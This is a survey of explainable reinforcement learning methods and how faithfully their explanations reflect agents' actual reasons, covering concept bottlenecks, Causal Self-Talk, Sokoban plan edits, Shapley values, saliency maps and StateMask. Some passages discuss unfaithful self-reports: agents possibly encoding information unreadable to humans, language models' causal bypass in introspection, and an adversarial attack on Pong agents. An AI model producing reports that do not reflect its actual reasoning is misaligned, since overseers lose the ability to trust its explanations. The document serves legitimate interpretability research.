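In many concept policies, both networks are trained together on the sum of the error in the concepts and the error in the reward. Training on reward can then push useful but unnamed information into the concepts. Ye and colleagues instead train g on labelled examples, freeze it, and then train f on reward, much as an ESP agent keeps its two updates separate. This removes the most direct route for leakage. But g's estimates may still vary slightly with something in the picture other than the named concepts, and f can learn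 to use that variation.

Direct evidence from policies is scarce. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a test on agents that had learned concepts and actions together in the multi-agent game Clean Up. At every step, the researchers replaced all the agents' concept estimates with the true values. If the agents had depended heavily on information hidden in these estimates, their performance should have dropped sharply, but it fell only slightly. This suggests that any leakage was small, though the test could have understated it because the true values also corrected the agents' ordinary mistakes, which may have offset some of the loss. Replacing only the estimates that were already correct after rounding would avoid this problem.

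Another test would compare a policy with the best policy that sees only the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this for classifiers, measuring leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. For ESP agents, researchers could feed C the simulated feature totals instead of the predicted ones and count how often the preferred action changes. Prediction errors could change the action even without leakage, so researchers would also need to check whether those errors carried information about the state.

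Other experiments show that concepts affect actions, which is easier to establish. In games with discrete concepts, Ye and colleagues changed each concept with a probability of 0.2. Rewards fell, then recovered as the researchers restored the true values. In a game where the agent fetches a key and opens a door, correcting only the concept for whether the door was open changed the agent's action. But concepts can affect actions without being accurate. When GPT-4o supplied the training labels for this game, the policy earned 83% of the maximum reward even though 31% of its concept estimates were wrong.

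*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) separates causal influence from meaning even more clearly. Pravetz sorted the internal features of agents that play Go on a small board into 64 clusters, then trained policies that received only the cluster's number. In 2,500 interventions on one policy, assigning a different cluster changed the move 69.4% of the time. Cluster numbers have no decimals that could carry hidden information, but the clusters are also unnamed. Another agent's network put every position it encountered during play into the same cluster, and its policy still won 98% of its games with a fixed strategy.

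Some newer designs make concepts less likely to have narrow meanings. In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents estimate action values only from concepts, which they learn without labels. Training also favors concepts that retain enough information for a decoder to rebuild everything the agent observes, and a short name attached afterwards will probably leave much of that out. In the "soft" policies of *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a second channel lets unnamed information bypass the concepts, so the concepts alone can't account for the action.

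Even a concept that matches its label exactly can mislead. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle in the video game Pong. A policy could therefore use the opponent's position as a substitute for the ball's, and a person reading the label might wrongly conclude that the agent was responding to its opponent's tactics.

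### A causal model used for training

An explanation model can also shape a policy without taking part in its decisions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing learn a model of how the environment works and use it both to train an agent and to explain its actions. Madumal and colleagues needed a person to draw the causal graph, but Yu, Ruan and Xing use a program to find it. For each pair of variables, the program tests whether the current value of the first helps predict the next value of the second when all the other current variables are known. To explain an action, the program simulates a few moves and follows the graph's arrows from the action to the rewards.

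In a StarCraft II task that gives one point for each new marine, the arrows ran from supply depots to barracks and then to marines. The explanation was that the agent built depots so it could build barracks and supply more marines. Yu and colleagues argue that training and explaining the agent with the same model makes explanations "more faithful to the agent's intention".

The pseudocode in the extended version of *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) shows that the causal model influences the policy only during training. The program updates the causal model with the agent's real moves, then trains a separate policy on moves the model simulates. When acting, the policy chooses an action from the current state without using the model. Deleting the depots' arrow after training would therefore change the explanation but not what the agent builds. If the agent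 instead searched the model before each move, a change to the model could change its next action.

The model can still affect which policy the agent learns. In the marine task, the program found no link between the number of workers and later income, because the agent had not sufficiently explored building workers. In simulations from that model, extra workers would bring in no extra money, so the agent would have less incentive to build them. The arrow missing from the graph could help explain a weakness in the policy, even though the graph is not an input to the policy.

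Yu and colleagues also tested the graphs in an environment with known causes and misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies, compared with 90.0% for a version that used only the network's attention weights. This is strong evidence that the graphs described that environment accurately, but the test did not measure why any policy chose its actions.

In their Lunar Lander example, the explanation and the policy are not even linked through training. The researchers fitted a causal model to 150,000 recorded moves, with some noise added, from a policy that had already finished learning. The model showed no causes for the spacecraft coming to rest, and they concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the policy. But they also attribute the missing causes to a lack of suitable examples. The data could lack such examples even if the policy was trying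 to bring the spacecraft to rest but seldom succeeded.

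## Heads that report beliefs, and training the agent to act on its own reports

Most agents aren't built around named predictions or concepts. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings usually has a memory, a long list of numbers that it updates with each observation and uses to compute its actions. A decoder can report beliefs from this memory, such as which room a parcel is in, without the policy being redesigned.

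### Reading beliefs from memory

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, trained agents to explore a simulated room with objects of up to 50 shapes and 10 colours. An agent earned one point for each object it visited, and after visiting them all it could earn the points again. A decoder used the agent's memory to answer questions such as "What is the color of the chair near the table?" in one word. A stop-gradient kept the decoder's training from changing the agent.

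The researchers scored the answers at the end of each episode, when the chair might be out of sight, so a correct answer often required the agent to have stored the colour. But the agent earned the same point for a red chair as for a blue one. The policy might have used colours to keep track of the objects it had visited, or ignored them. Some of the agents also learned to predict their future observations, which encouraged them to store colours even if the policy didn't use that information.

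Reports about things that matter to the task are more likely to fit an agent's behaviour. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) studied networks with a memory as the networks learned Q-values. They measured the mutual information between the memory and the correct beliefs about the surroundings, meaning how much the memory reduces uncertainty about those beliefs. The mutual information rose during training for variables that affect the best action and fell for irrelevant ones.

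A good decoder and a good policy will then agree, because both use the same memory. But the report still has no effect on what the policy does, and making the decoder more accurate can't change this.

### Why sending the report back does little

The obvious repair is to give the agent its own report as an input. Let m_t be the memory at step t, x_t the observation and z_t the report. An ordinary agent updates its memory with a learned function f:

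m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t)

Roy and colleagues call the repaired version a re-routed decoder. It adds the report to the update:

m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)

The report can now affect the action, but the agent has little reason to use it, because the head computed z_t from m_t. Using it can make the agent worse. Suppose the robot's memory supports a 70% chance that the customer is in the red room and a 30% chance of the blue room, and the head samples its report with those probabilities. A robot that follows its memory always tries the red room and is right 70% of the time. One that follows the report is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so training would teach the robot to ignore the report.

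Now suppose the robot's memory is blank and the customer could be in any of four rooms. A guess is right 25% of the time, while the same report is still right 58% of the time. The robot now does better by using the report because it no longer has the information the report was based on.

### Causal Self-Talk

Causal Self-Talk (CST), the method of Roy and colleagues, creates this situation deliberately during training:

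1. The agent acts normally up to step t, and the head produces a report z_t from the memory m_t.
2. The program replaces m_t with a memory m_s from an earlier step s of the same episode, but keeps the report.
3. The agent combines the old memory, the current report and the next observation into a new memory, m′_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_s), and chooses its actions from that.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the agent behaves well despite the replacement.

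The old memory contains nothing the agent has learned since step s, so the agent has to get that information from the report or rediscover it. The head also keeps learning from labelled examples, which tie each report to its ordinary meaning. Without labels, the agent could pass itself the same information in a code that nobody else could read.

Roy and colleagues tried three definitions of behaving well. In the reward version, CST-RL, the agent keeps acting in the real environment after the replacement and learns from the rewards. This is easy to program. If the old memory always comes from the start of the episode, the replacement amounts to occasionally wiping the agent's memory. But the agent needs extra experience, some of which it must gather while acting on a damaged memory.

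The memory reconstruction version, CST-MR, trains the agent to restore the memory it would otherwise have had. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the squared distance between the two memories:

L_MR = ‖m′_{t+1} − m_{t+1}‖²

This works on recorded episodes, so the agent never has to act with the wrong memory. But the target includes everything in the memory, even details that don't affect behaviour. In the experiments the memory core had 512 units, while the most detailed report only gave a room for each of four objects, which is too little information to rebuild the whole memory. Roy and colleagues also expect this version to work poorly when an agent's memory is very large or varies in length.

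The imitation version, CST-PD, trains the agent to recover its own policy (PD stands for policy distillation). It compares the policy π that the agent followed with the policy π′ that it computes after the replacement:

L_PD = Σ γ(k) · KL(π_{t+k} ‖ π′_{t+k})

The sum runs over later steps k. KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and γ(k) weights each step. This version also uses recorded episodes, and it doesn't require the agent to restore details that have no effect on its actions. But matching actions step by step may not capture the features of behaviour that matter most. Roy and colleagues suggest that better imitation methods could help.

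### Finding the right duck

They tested CST on a task called DaxDucks, in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four invented tags, such as "dax" or "plork". The agent starts each trial in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai". The agent has to enter a duck's room and face the duck to read its tag. Touching any duck ends the trial, and touching the right one earns a point.

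The program shuffles the tags between trials only one time in ten, so an agent that remembers them can often go straight to the right room. Episodes last 5,000 steps, and trained agents earned about 200 points per episode, or one every 25 steps.

Some agents reported a room for every tag, which Roy and colleagues call the one-hot form. Others produced a sentence about only the requested tag, such as "The dax is in the red room." The labels for both came from the tags' true locations. All replacement memories came from the start of the episode. In CST-RL, each step had a 3% chance of a memory reset.

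To measure correlational faithfulness, the researchers recorded which room the agent visited after the central room and the probability the head had assigned to the requested tag being there. To measure causal faithfulness, they inserted a made-up report at the start of each trial that placed the requested tag in a randomly chosen room, then recorded how often the agent went there next. An agent that ignored the report would go there a quarter of the time.

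Without intervention, the ordinary decoder matched behaviour about as well as CST did. Under intervention, it did no better than chance, as its design guarantees, and the re-routed decoder was only slightly above chance. All three versions of CST substantially raised causal faithfulness in the one-hot form, and two also worked with sentences.

| Version | Training after a memory reset | Causal faithfulness, one-hot | Causal faithfulness, sentences |
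|---|---|---|---|
| CST-RL | Earn reward | Large gain | Largest gain |
| CST-PD | Imitate its own policy | Large gain | Moderate gain |
| CST-MR | Restore the memory | Large gain | Little gain, or the agent learned the task poorly |

Sentences gave weaker results overall. Roy and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence covers one tag while the one-hot report covers all four. After a reset, an agent that receives a sentence about the dax still has to search for the other tags in later trials.

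The difference between CST and both the ordinary and re-routed decoders is strong evidence that the training matters, because the re-routed decoder has the same path from report to action as CST. All the agents earned similarly high rewards, so the reports reduced performance little, if at all, in this task.

In a final test, the researchers shuffled the tags before every trial, so the agent's memory of them was useless, and inserted reports giving the correct locations. Agents trained with CST could use this information to earn more reward, and CST-RL agents used it best. A person could therefore guide the agent by editing its reports.

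### The blank memory

Each of these interventions included a memory reset, which Roy and colleagues acknowledge their agents need before an inserted report can work properly. This limits what the causal test shows, because an agent with a blank memory has nothing to rely on except the inserted report.

A network could learn to use its memory when it has one and the report when it doesn't. It would pass the causal test, but when its memory isn't reset, its report might affect its actions no more than an ordinary decoder's would. To test this, researchers could leave the memory intact, insert false reports or blank the report, and check whether the agent's choices change.

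The resets can instead test whether the report contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour. If an agent with a blank memory and its own true report makes the same choices it would have made with its full memory, the report must contain, or let the agent recover, whatever those choices depended on. CST-PD trains for this directly. An agent could pass this test even if it normally relies on its memory, so passing would show that the report is a good summary, not that it causes the agent's actions.

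A report this complete is practical in DaxDucks, where the locations of four tags are nearly all the agent needs to remember. A delivery robot whose memory was reset this way would also lose its record of wet floors, closed lifts and parcels already delivered. Resetting to a more recent memory would preserve most of that record, but the robot would then have to combine the report with what it still remembered. Roy and colleagues proposed this more general version but did not test it.

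Another limitation is that the labels record where the ducks are, not where the agent believes they are. A head trained this way learns to predict the ducks' locations from the agent's memory. Suppose the agent saw the dax in the red room on its last trial. If every shuffled arrangement is equally likely, the probability that the dax is still there is 92.5% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25). A well-trained head would report that figure even if the policy treated the location as certain or acted as if shuffles were common.

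These labels are easy to get in a simulator, which always has the true locations, but may be scarce in a real building. Roy and colleagues leave open how well the method would work with fewer labels or in situations the head wasn't trained on.

### Former reasons or new ones

Training an agent to follow its reports could reveal why it already acted as it did, or it could give the agent new reasons to act. Suppose the delivery robot habitually avoids a corridor that is safe. Under CST-RL, the most useful report after a reset is the true one, that the corridor is safe, and the robot gets more reward if it learns to act on that report. Its report and behaviour then agree, but only because the behaviour has changed, and the report doesn't explain why the robot used to avoid the corridor.

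CST-PD would instead encourage the robot to keep making the detour, because it trains the robot to imitate itself. Roy and colleagues therefore describe it as aiming at faithfulness by design. They warn that CST-RL may have done well partly because reporting truthfully in DaxDucks is also the best way to earn reward. But even CST-PD teaches the agent a second way to arrive at the same actions, which may not resemble the original one.

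The best evidence on how such training changes a model comes from language models. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model to predict how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. They made the training labels by running the original model with and without that part. The training also changed some of the model's answers, so a label made from the original model could be wrong for the trained model.

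When the correct explanation differed between the two models, the new model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though all the labels described the original model. This result depended on an extra training term that kept the new model's answers close to the original's. Without that term, the new model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than itself.

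Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt to another in the hint task. Changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the extra term. This is good evidence that the model trained with the term computed its answers and explanations from much of the same internal information. But its reports described the model as it was after training. If the same holds for a robot, training it after an accident to explain itself would be a poor way to find the cause.

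Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, also tested whether language models' reports depend on the internal state they describe. They trained models to report the activity of one of their own neurons. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activity, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to use other signals that normally varied with the neuron, a problem the researchers call causal bypass.

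They largely fixed this by overwriting the neuron with random values during training and teaching the model to report those values. The reports also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali for a model trained on English. But the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training.

In one variation, Tang and colleagues used ordinary training but switched off the trained changes while the model read the text, so training could affect only how it processed the question. Reports on ordinary text were about as accurate as before, but they followed the overwritten values no better than chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that models cannot report some of their natural signals until training changes the network. For those signals, training seems to have created the link between state and report rather than uncovered an existing one.

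Belief heads could have the same problem. The delivery robot's memory might store the customer's location twice, with the robot steering by one copy and the head reading the other. Researchers could detect this by editing the memory and checking whether the report and the action change together, but not by editing the report, as Roy and colleagues do.

### Editing the plans of Sokoban agents

Researchers can avoid the problem of new reasons by leaving the agent's training alone and editing the finished network. In their Sokoban experiments, Bush and colleagues edited the plans that their classifiers had found in the agent's memory.

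Each of the agent's three layers has 32 memory values for each square of the board. For each square, a classifier picks one of four directions, or "never" if the agent will not use that square again. It scores each answer by multiplying the 32 values by that answer's own list of weights, then picks the answer with the highest score. To steer the agent off the short route in levels that also had a long one, the researchers added the "never" weights to the memory values of the short route's squares at every step.

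They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own route and another 200 for a box's route. In their examples, the plan the classifiers read after the edit also followed the long route, so the edits seem to have changed the plan and not just the next move. The random edits to the last layer sent the agent the long way 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five sets of weights. Some random edits must therefore have worked quite often, so a single successful edit would have been weak evidence that the classifier had found a plan.

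A classifier can still include memory values that merely accompany the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues, in their work on path channels, inspected all 96 channels of a similar network by hand and edited the relevant ones directly. They counted how often each kind of edit made the agent take a different move that they had chosen:

| What the plan describes | Edits based on classifiers | Edits to channels |
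|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will go | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Where the agent will go | 20.7% | 53.2% |

They conclude that the classifiers gave weight to channels that predicted the plan but didn't help cause the action. The scores for the agent's own movements are lower partly because those channels affect its choice only when it isn't pushing a box.

Edits to the channels for the next action succeeded about 99% of the time, but those channels would make a poor explanation because they contain little more than the move the agent is about to make. The path channels give an experimenter less control over the next move but contain much more of the reason for it. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen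 path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

Nobody had trained this network to explain itself, so the edits tested the process that already produced its behaviour. The method is laborious, and even after inspecting every channel, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of them. An automatic labelling method later gave similar results on four more networks, but all had the same design and played the same game.

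Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent's preference for short routes has a cause one would not guess from the rewards. The network extends possible paths a few squares at a time from the boxes and the targets, and it tends to choose whichever path connects first, which is usually the shorter one. The path channels do not represent a route's length, although the agent loses 0.1 points for each step in Sokoban and one would naturally assume that it takes short routes to lose fewer points. The researchers used what they had learned about this process to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

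## Attributing value to features and moments

Many researchers score the features an agent observes or the moments in a run without examining its network's internals, such as its memory. Most of these methods explain a policy that has already finished training, so they cannot have changed it. The scores can describe how observations cause actions or how actions affect return. A score can be accurate about one of these links without providing any information about the other.

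### Sharing credit between two features

Suppose the delivery robot observes a staircase and the weight of its load, and takes the long route. To divide the credit for that choice between the two features, someone hides one or both of them and records how likely the robot is to take that route.

| Visible features | Chance of the long route |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Load | 0.6 |
| Staircase | 0.8 |
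| Both | 1.0 |

Revealing the staircase first adds 0.3, and revealing it after the load adds 0.4. The average, 0.35, is the staircase's Shapley value. The load adds 0.1 when revealed first and 0.2 when revealed after the staircase, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.5 to 1.0.

With more features, the Shapley value averages over every order in which someone could reveal them:

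φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, C ranges over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(C) is the result when only the features in C are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in C, and no others, come before i. For the robot that weighed parcels against safety, averaging the two orders gives the same division as integrated gradients.

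Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies four rules: the credits add up to the total, features that always contribute equally get equal credit, a feature that never changes anything gets none, and the credits for a weighted sum of two results are the same weighted sum of the separate credits. But the rules don't determine what v(C) should be. A trained policy needs all its inputs, so researchers have to decide what it means to hide some of them.

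Conditional averaging fills in a hidden feature from states that the agent visits and that match the visible features. Marginal averaging fills it in from all the visited states. The two methods give different results for the robot whose network responds only to the red carpet that lay in front of every staircase in training. Conditional averaging gives the carpet and the staircase equal credit, because either one is enough to predict what the robot will do. Marginal averaging gives all the credit to the carpet, but it has to query the policy on staircases without carpets, which the robot has never seen.

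*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) mainly uses conditional averaging, because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. Marginal averaging still seems better here for finding out what turns the robot's wheels.

### Actions, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues apply the formula to three quantities that earlier work often confused. Behaviour is the probability of an action. The outcome is the return the agent gets if it acts only on the visible features whenever it is in the state being explained, and acts normally elsewhere. A prediction is the agent's or an observer's estimate of the return, and hiding features when making this estimate does not change what the agent does.

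Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. The next sign points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the car's return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route. The credits at that junction are:

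| What the credit is for | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right, if the car turns at random when it can't see the arrow | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turning right, with conditional averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return obtained | 0 | 0 |
| Return predicted, with conditional averaging | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The arrow makes the car turn right but gets no credit for the return, because both turns give the same return. If the car ignores the distance, the distance gets no credit for the turn, but it still affects the prediction. An observer who had not seen the sign would estimate 8.5, the average for the two junctions. Learning that the car is 10 miles away lowers the estimate to 8.

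This contrast partly depends on using different rules for hidden features. With conditional averaging throughout, the distance also gets credit for the turn, because "10 miles" appears only where the arrow points right. With marginal averaging, if the policy uses only the arrow and the estimate uses only the distance, the arrow gets all the credit for the turn (0.5) and the distance gets all the credit for the prediction (−0.5). An actor and a critic could divide their inputs this way, so a map of what the critic responds to may be a poor guide to what the actor responds to.

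Attributing an agent's predictions to features can also miss the features that matter to its play. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Beechey and colleagues consider a position where the agent must block a line or lose. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block. But all nine squares get zero credit for the prediction, because the expected result is a draw from every position.

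Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as the limit of what is feasible. Explaining an agent that sees a screen with thousands of pixels requires a method that takes less computation.

### What highlighted pixels failed to show

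Saliency maps are often used to explain agents that take images as input. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch at a time and measure how much the output changes.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three hypotheses of their own, using versions of Atari games whose state they could edit.

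In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which fitted a popular belief that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. But when the researchers slid the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. If the agent had been aiming at the tunnel, the highlight should have followed it.

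In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the agent's reward over time, typically because the agent died early, but the highlight hardly changed. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27, so the score's brightness was almost no guide to how much an edit would lower the reward.

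Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. But moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness.

The maps correctly showed that blurring a patch changed the output. The mistake was to infer that the agent was thinking about tunnels or nearby enemies. In the Breakout and enemy tests, Atrey and colleagues measured whether the highlight changed, but not whether the agent still aimed at tunnels or avoided enemies. The tests therefore show that the maps were poor evidence for the claims, which could still be true. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by experiment.

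### Training a network to draw the map

Blurring one patch at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a network called VisionMask to draw a whole map for each available action:

1. The network gives every pixel a score from 0 to 1 for each action.
2. For each map, a program makes one picture that keeps the highlighted pixels and fills the rest with background, and another that does the opposite.
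3. The agent, whose weights stay fixed, receives both pictures.
4. Training adjusts VisionMask according to the agent's responses.

VisionMask's loss has three parts. The action part favours a map whose highlighted pixels lead the agent to its original choice. To separate that choice from its alternatives, it also pushes the maps for other actions to make the original choice less likely. Another part pushes the agent towards choosing all actions equally often when it sees only the pixels a map leaves out. The last part limits the highlighted area, because otherwise VisionMask could highlight everything.

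When the agent saw only the pixels VisionMask highlighted, it chose the same action in 95.9% of test frames from Super Mario Bros. The figure was 16.9% for two older methods that disturb parts of the picture, and 92.2% for another trained mask. The older methods did much better in a driving simulator, at 92.7% and 97.6%, against VisionMask's 98.1%. In two further tests, the researchers added or removed pixels in order of importance and measured the probability of the chosen action. VisionMask did best on both tests in all six environments, except on the removal test in Super Mario Bros.

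This is evidence from intervention, because the pictures go through the real policy. But VisionMask is trained to do nearly the same thing that the test measures. It could learn to find a patch that, shown against a plain background, makes the agent press "left", even if the agent was responding to something else in the full picture. The score also depends on the background. In one comparison, adding pixels scored 67.5 with the game's own background and 51.7 with black.

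Removing whole objects is a more convincing check. In the researchers' examples, removing a highlighted Piranha Plant changed Mario's action from moving left to jumping right, and removing a shark stopped a submarine from firing. These edits remove objects that a person would name, as Atrey and colleagues wanted, but they are only a few illustrations. Kim and colleagues go further in Crafter by editing the game's state and checking a predicted action.

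Zuo and colleagues also asked 63 people whether the maps helped them understand the agents, and over 89% found them helpful. Such ratings measure how plausible the maps seem to people, not how faithfully they reflect the agents' reasons for acting.

### Training a network to find the decisive moments

Some moments matter much more than others. In Pong, the player can move almost at random while the ball is flying away, but not when it is about to reach the paddle. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second agent to find the moments that determine the return.

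At every step, this second agent either lets the player's action through or replaces it with a random one. The player's policy stays fixed. Training tries to solve

minimise |η(original) − η(masked)|

where η is the expected total reward, and the masked policy is the player with some of its actions replaced. A further condition requires the second agent to replace at least a certain share of actions, since it could otherwise keep the reward unchanged by doing nothing. The importance of a moment is the probability that the second agent leaves the player's action alone.

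The absolute value makes training awkward because a simple program that corrected the masked reward whenever it was too low or too high might keep overshooting. Cheng and colleagues restrict each update so that, in theory, the gap never grows.

Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original agent's by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most, so the actions it replaced mostly didn't matter. A second test ran each game up to the stretch marked as most important, forced random actions there, and let the agent finish normally. In every game, the stretches StateMask chose scored higher on this test than those chosen by three other methods, which shows that the marked moments matter a lot.

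An attack on the agents gave similar evidence. In Pong, attacking the 10% of time steps chosen by StateMask lowered the agent's winning rate by 84.9 percentage points, while attacking the steps with the highest estimated value lowered it by only 0.4 points. A critic's estimate of how good a situation is can therefore be a very poor guide to whether the next action matters.

The method can miss moments whose effects cancel out, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a random move would lower the delivery robot's score by 20 points at one junction but raise it by 20 at another, where the policy makes a mistake. Randomising both moves leaves the total unchanged, so StateMask could mark both junctions as unimportant.

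Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the training. The second agent maximises the masked player's reward plus a small bonus for each action it replaces:

R′ = R + αm

Here m is 1 if the mask replaces the action and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the size of the bonus. This removes the absolute value, but it assumes that in every state, random actions are no better on average than the policy's own, so the masked player can't beat the original. The new version matched StateMask's fidelity and took 16.8% less time to train.

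The assumption fails where the policy makes its worst mistakes. The second agent can get more reward by replacing those actions, so it may mark those moments as unimportant. In the earlier work, Cheng and colleagues found that directly maximising the masked player's reward gave less faithful explanations for poorly trained policies. This is a concern for RICE because it is meant to improve policies that have stopped improving.

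RICE restarts training from a mixture of ordinary starting points and the moments it marks. In a driving task, this raised the average score from 10.3 to 17.0, while using randomly chosen moments raised it to 11.7. The marked moments were useful for training, though the method can overlook some mistakes.

Later work extends the idea to other kinds of agents. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) has several agents share the critical states they find so that they don't explore the same ones repeatedly. *CARL* (2025) studies a language-model agent that searches the web, and reports that resampling most of its actions hardly changes the reward, while a few actions affect it greatly.

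*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) presents a method for finding important moments without intervening on the agent. A network learns to predict the return from a video, and masks then identify the frames to which its prediction is most sensitive. Those frames may help predict the return even if the agent's actions in them did not determine it. A picture of the delivery robot lying at the bottom of the stairs would be a strong predictor of a low return, but by then the robot could no longer prevent the fall.

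### Nudging every action

StateMask replaces actions completely. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead add a small random shift to every action, such as slightly more or less torque, and record the return. They then look for a simple causal model that accounts for the results.

The model has a single cause, Z, and a single effect, the return Y:

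Y = αZ + noise

Z summarises the states and actions of a whole episode. It is a sum of learned curves, one for each variable at each time, so the researchers can display it as heat maps. A second function converts shifts in the actions into a shift in Z. The goal of training is for two procedures to give the same distribution of Z and Y. In the first, the researchers shift the real actions and then summarise what happened. In the second, they convert the shifts in the actions into a shift in Z and apply it to the small model.

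Different summaries could fit the same data, so Kekić and colleagues prove a uniqueness result. If an exact summary exists, it is the only one, apart from multiplying Z by a constant or adding a constant to it. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Random noise is added to the variables, and the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as is true of Gaussian noise. Otherwise the noise could blur away the difference between two summaries.
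- Z has some effect on the return.
- The two procedures agree exactly for every possible shift in every state and action variable.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact summary exists. Kekić and colleagues describe a class of systems that have one, and their program recovered the known answer in ten artificial examples. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, they shift only the actions and the match is approximate, so the theorem cannot rule out other explanations of those agents.

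The explanations still revealed useful facts. One policy had learned to swing a pendulum upright, a task that is the same in both directions. The heat maps suggested that it did better clockwise than anticlockwise, and the average rewards from the two sets of starting positions confirmed this. The maps for another policy suggested that more negative torque near the end of an episode would raise the return. The researchers found that this policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then swung it through a full turn to recover.

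They also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. Low rewards were associated with swinging forward too early and with balls that bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outside edge of the table. A plot of 400 missed balls was consistent with the findings about ball position. But the researchers shifted only the robot's actions, not the ball, so the heat maps for the ball show when the robot does badly, not how it uses the ball's position to choose an action.

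### Which link each method tests

The table sorts the methods by what the researchers changed and what they measured afterwards.

| Method | What changes | What is measured | Causal link tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for actions, marginal averaging | Input features | Action | Input to action |
| Shapley values for actions, conditional averaging | Nothing, since it averages over visited states | Action | Neither |
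| Shapley values for outcomes, conditional averaging | Action probabilities in one state | Return | Action to return |
| Shapley values for predictions | Features available to the estimate | Estimated return | Neither |
| Blurred patches and VisionMask | Pixels | Action | Input to action |
| StateMask and RICE | Actions | Return | Action to return |
| Kekić and colleagues | Actions | Return | Action to return |
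| Return predicted from videos | Frames shown to the predictor | Predicted return | Neither |

Correctly identifying which feature and which moment mattered does not show why the policy acted. For the robot that responds to red carpet, VisionMask might highlight the carpet, and StateMask might mark the junction as decisive because a random turn there could lead to a fall. These results would not show that the robot avoids the carpet because it expects a fall, since a robot that had simply copied another robot's turns, without ever estimating a reward, could produce the same results.

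## Explanations in words trained together with actions

Unlike a heat map that highlights a staircase, a sentence can state how the staircase affected the robot's choice. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to produce sentences while they learned to act, and this made the agents much better at their tasks. The sentences were still unreliable evidence of why the agents acted.

### Sentences that teach the agent

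The basic task puts the agent in a room with four objects, one of which is the odd one out. In the two-dimensional version, the objects vary in colour, shape, texture and position. The odd one out is unique in one of these respects, and all the other features come in pairs. The agent has to compare all four objects, because an object whose partner it hasn't seen also looks unique.

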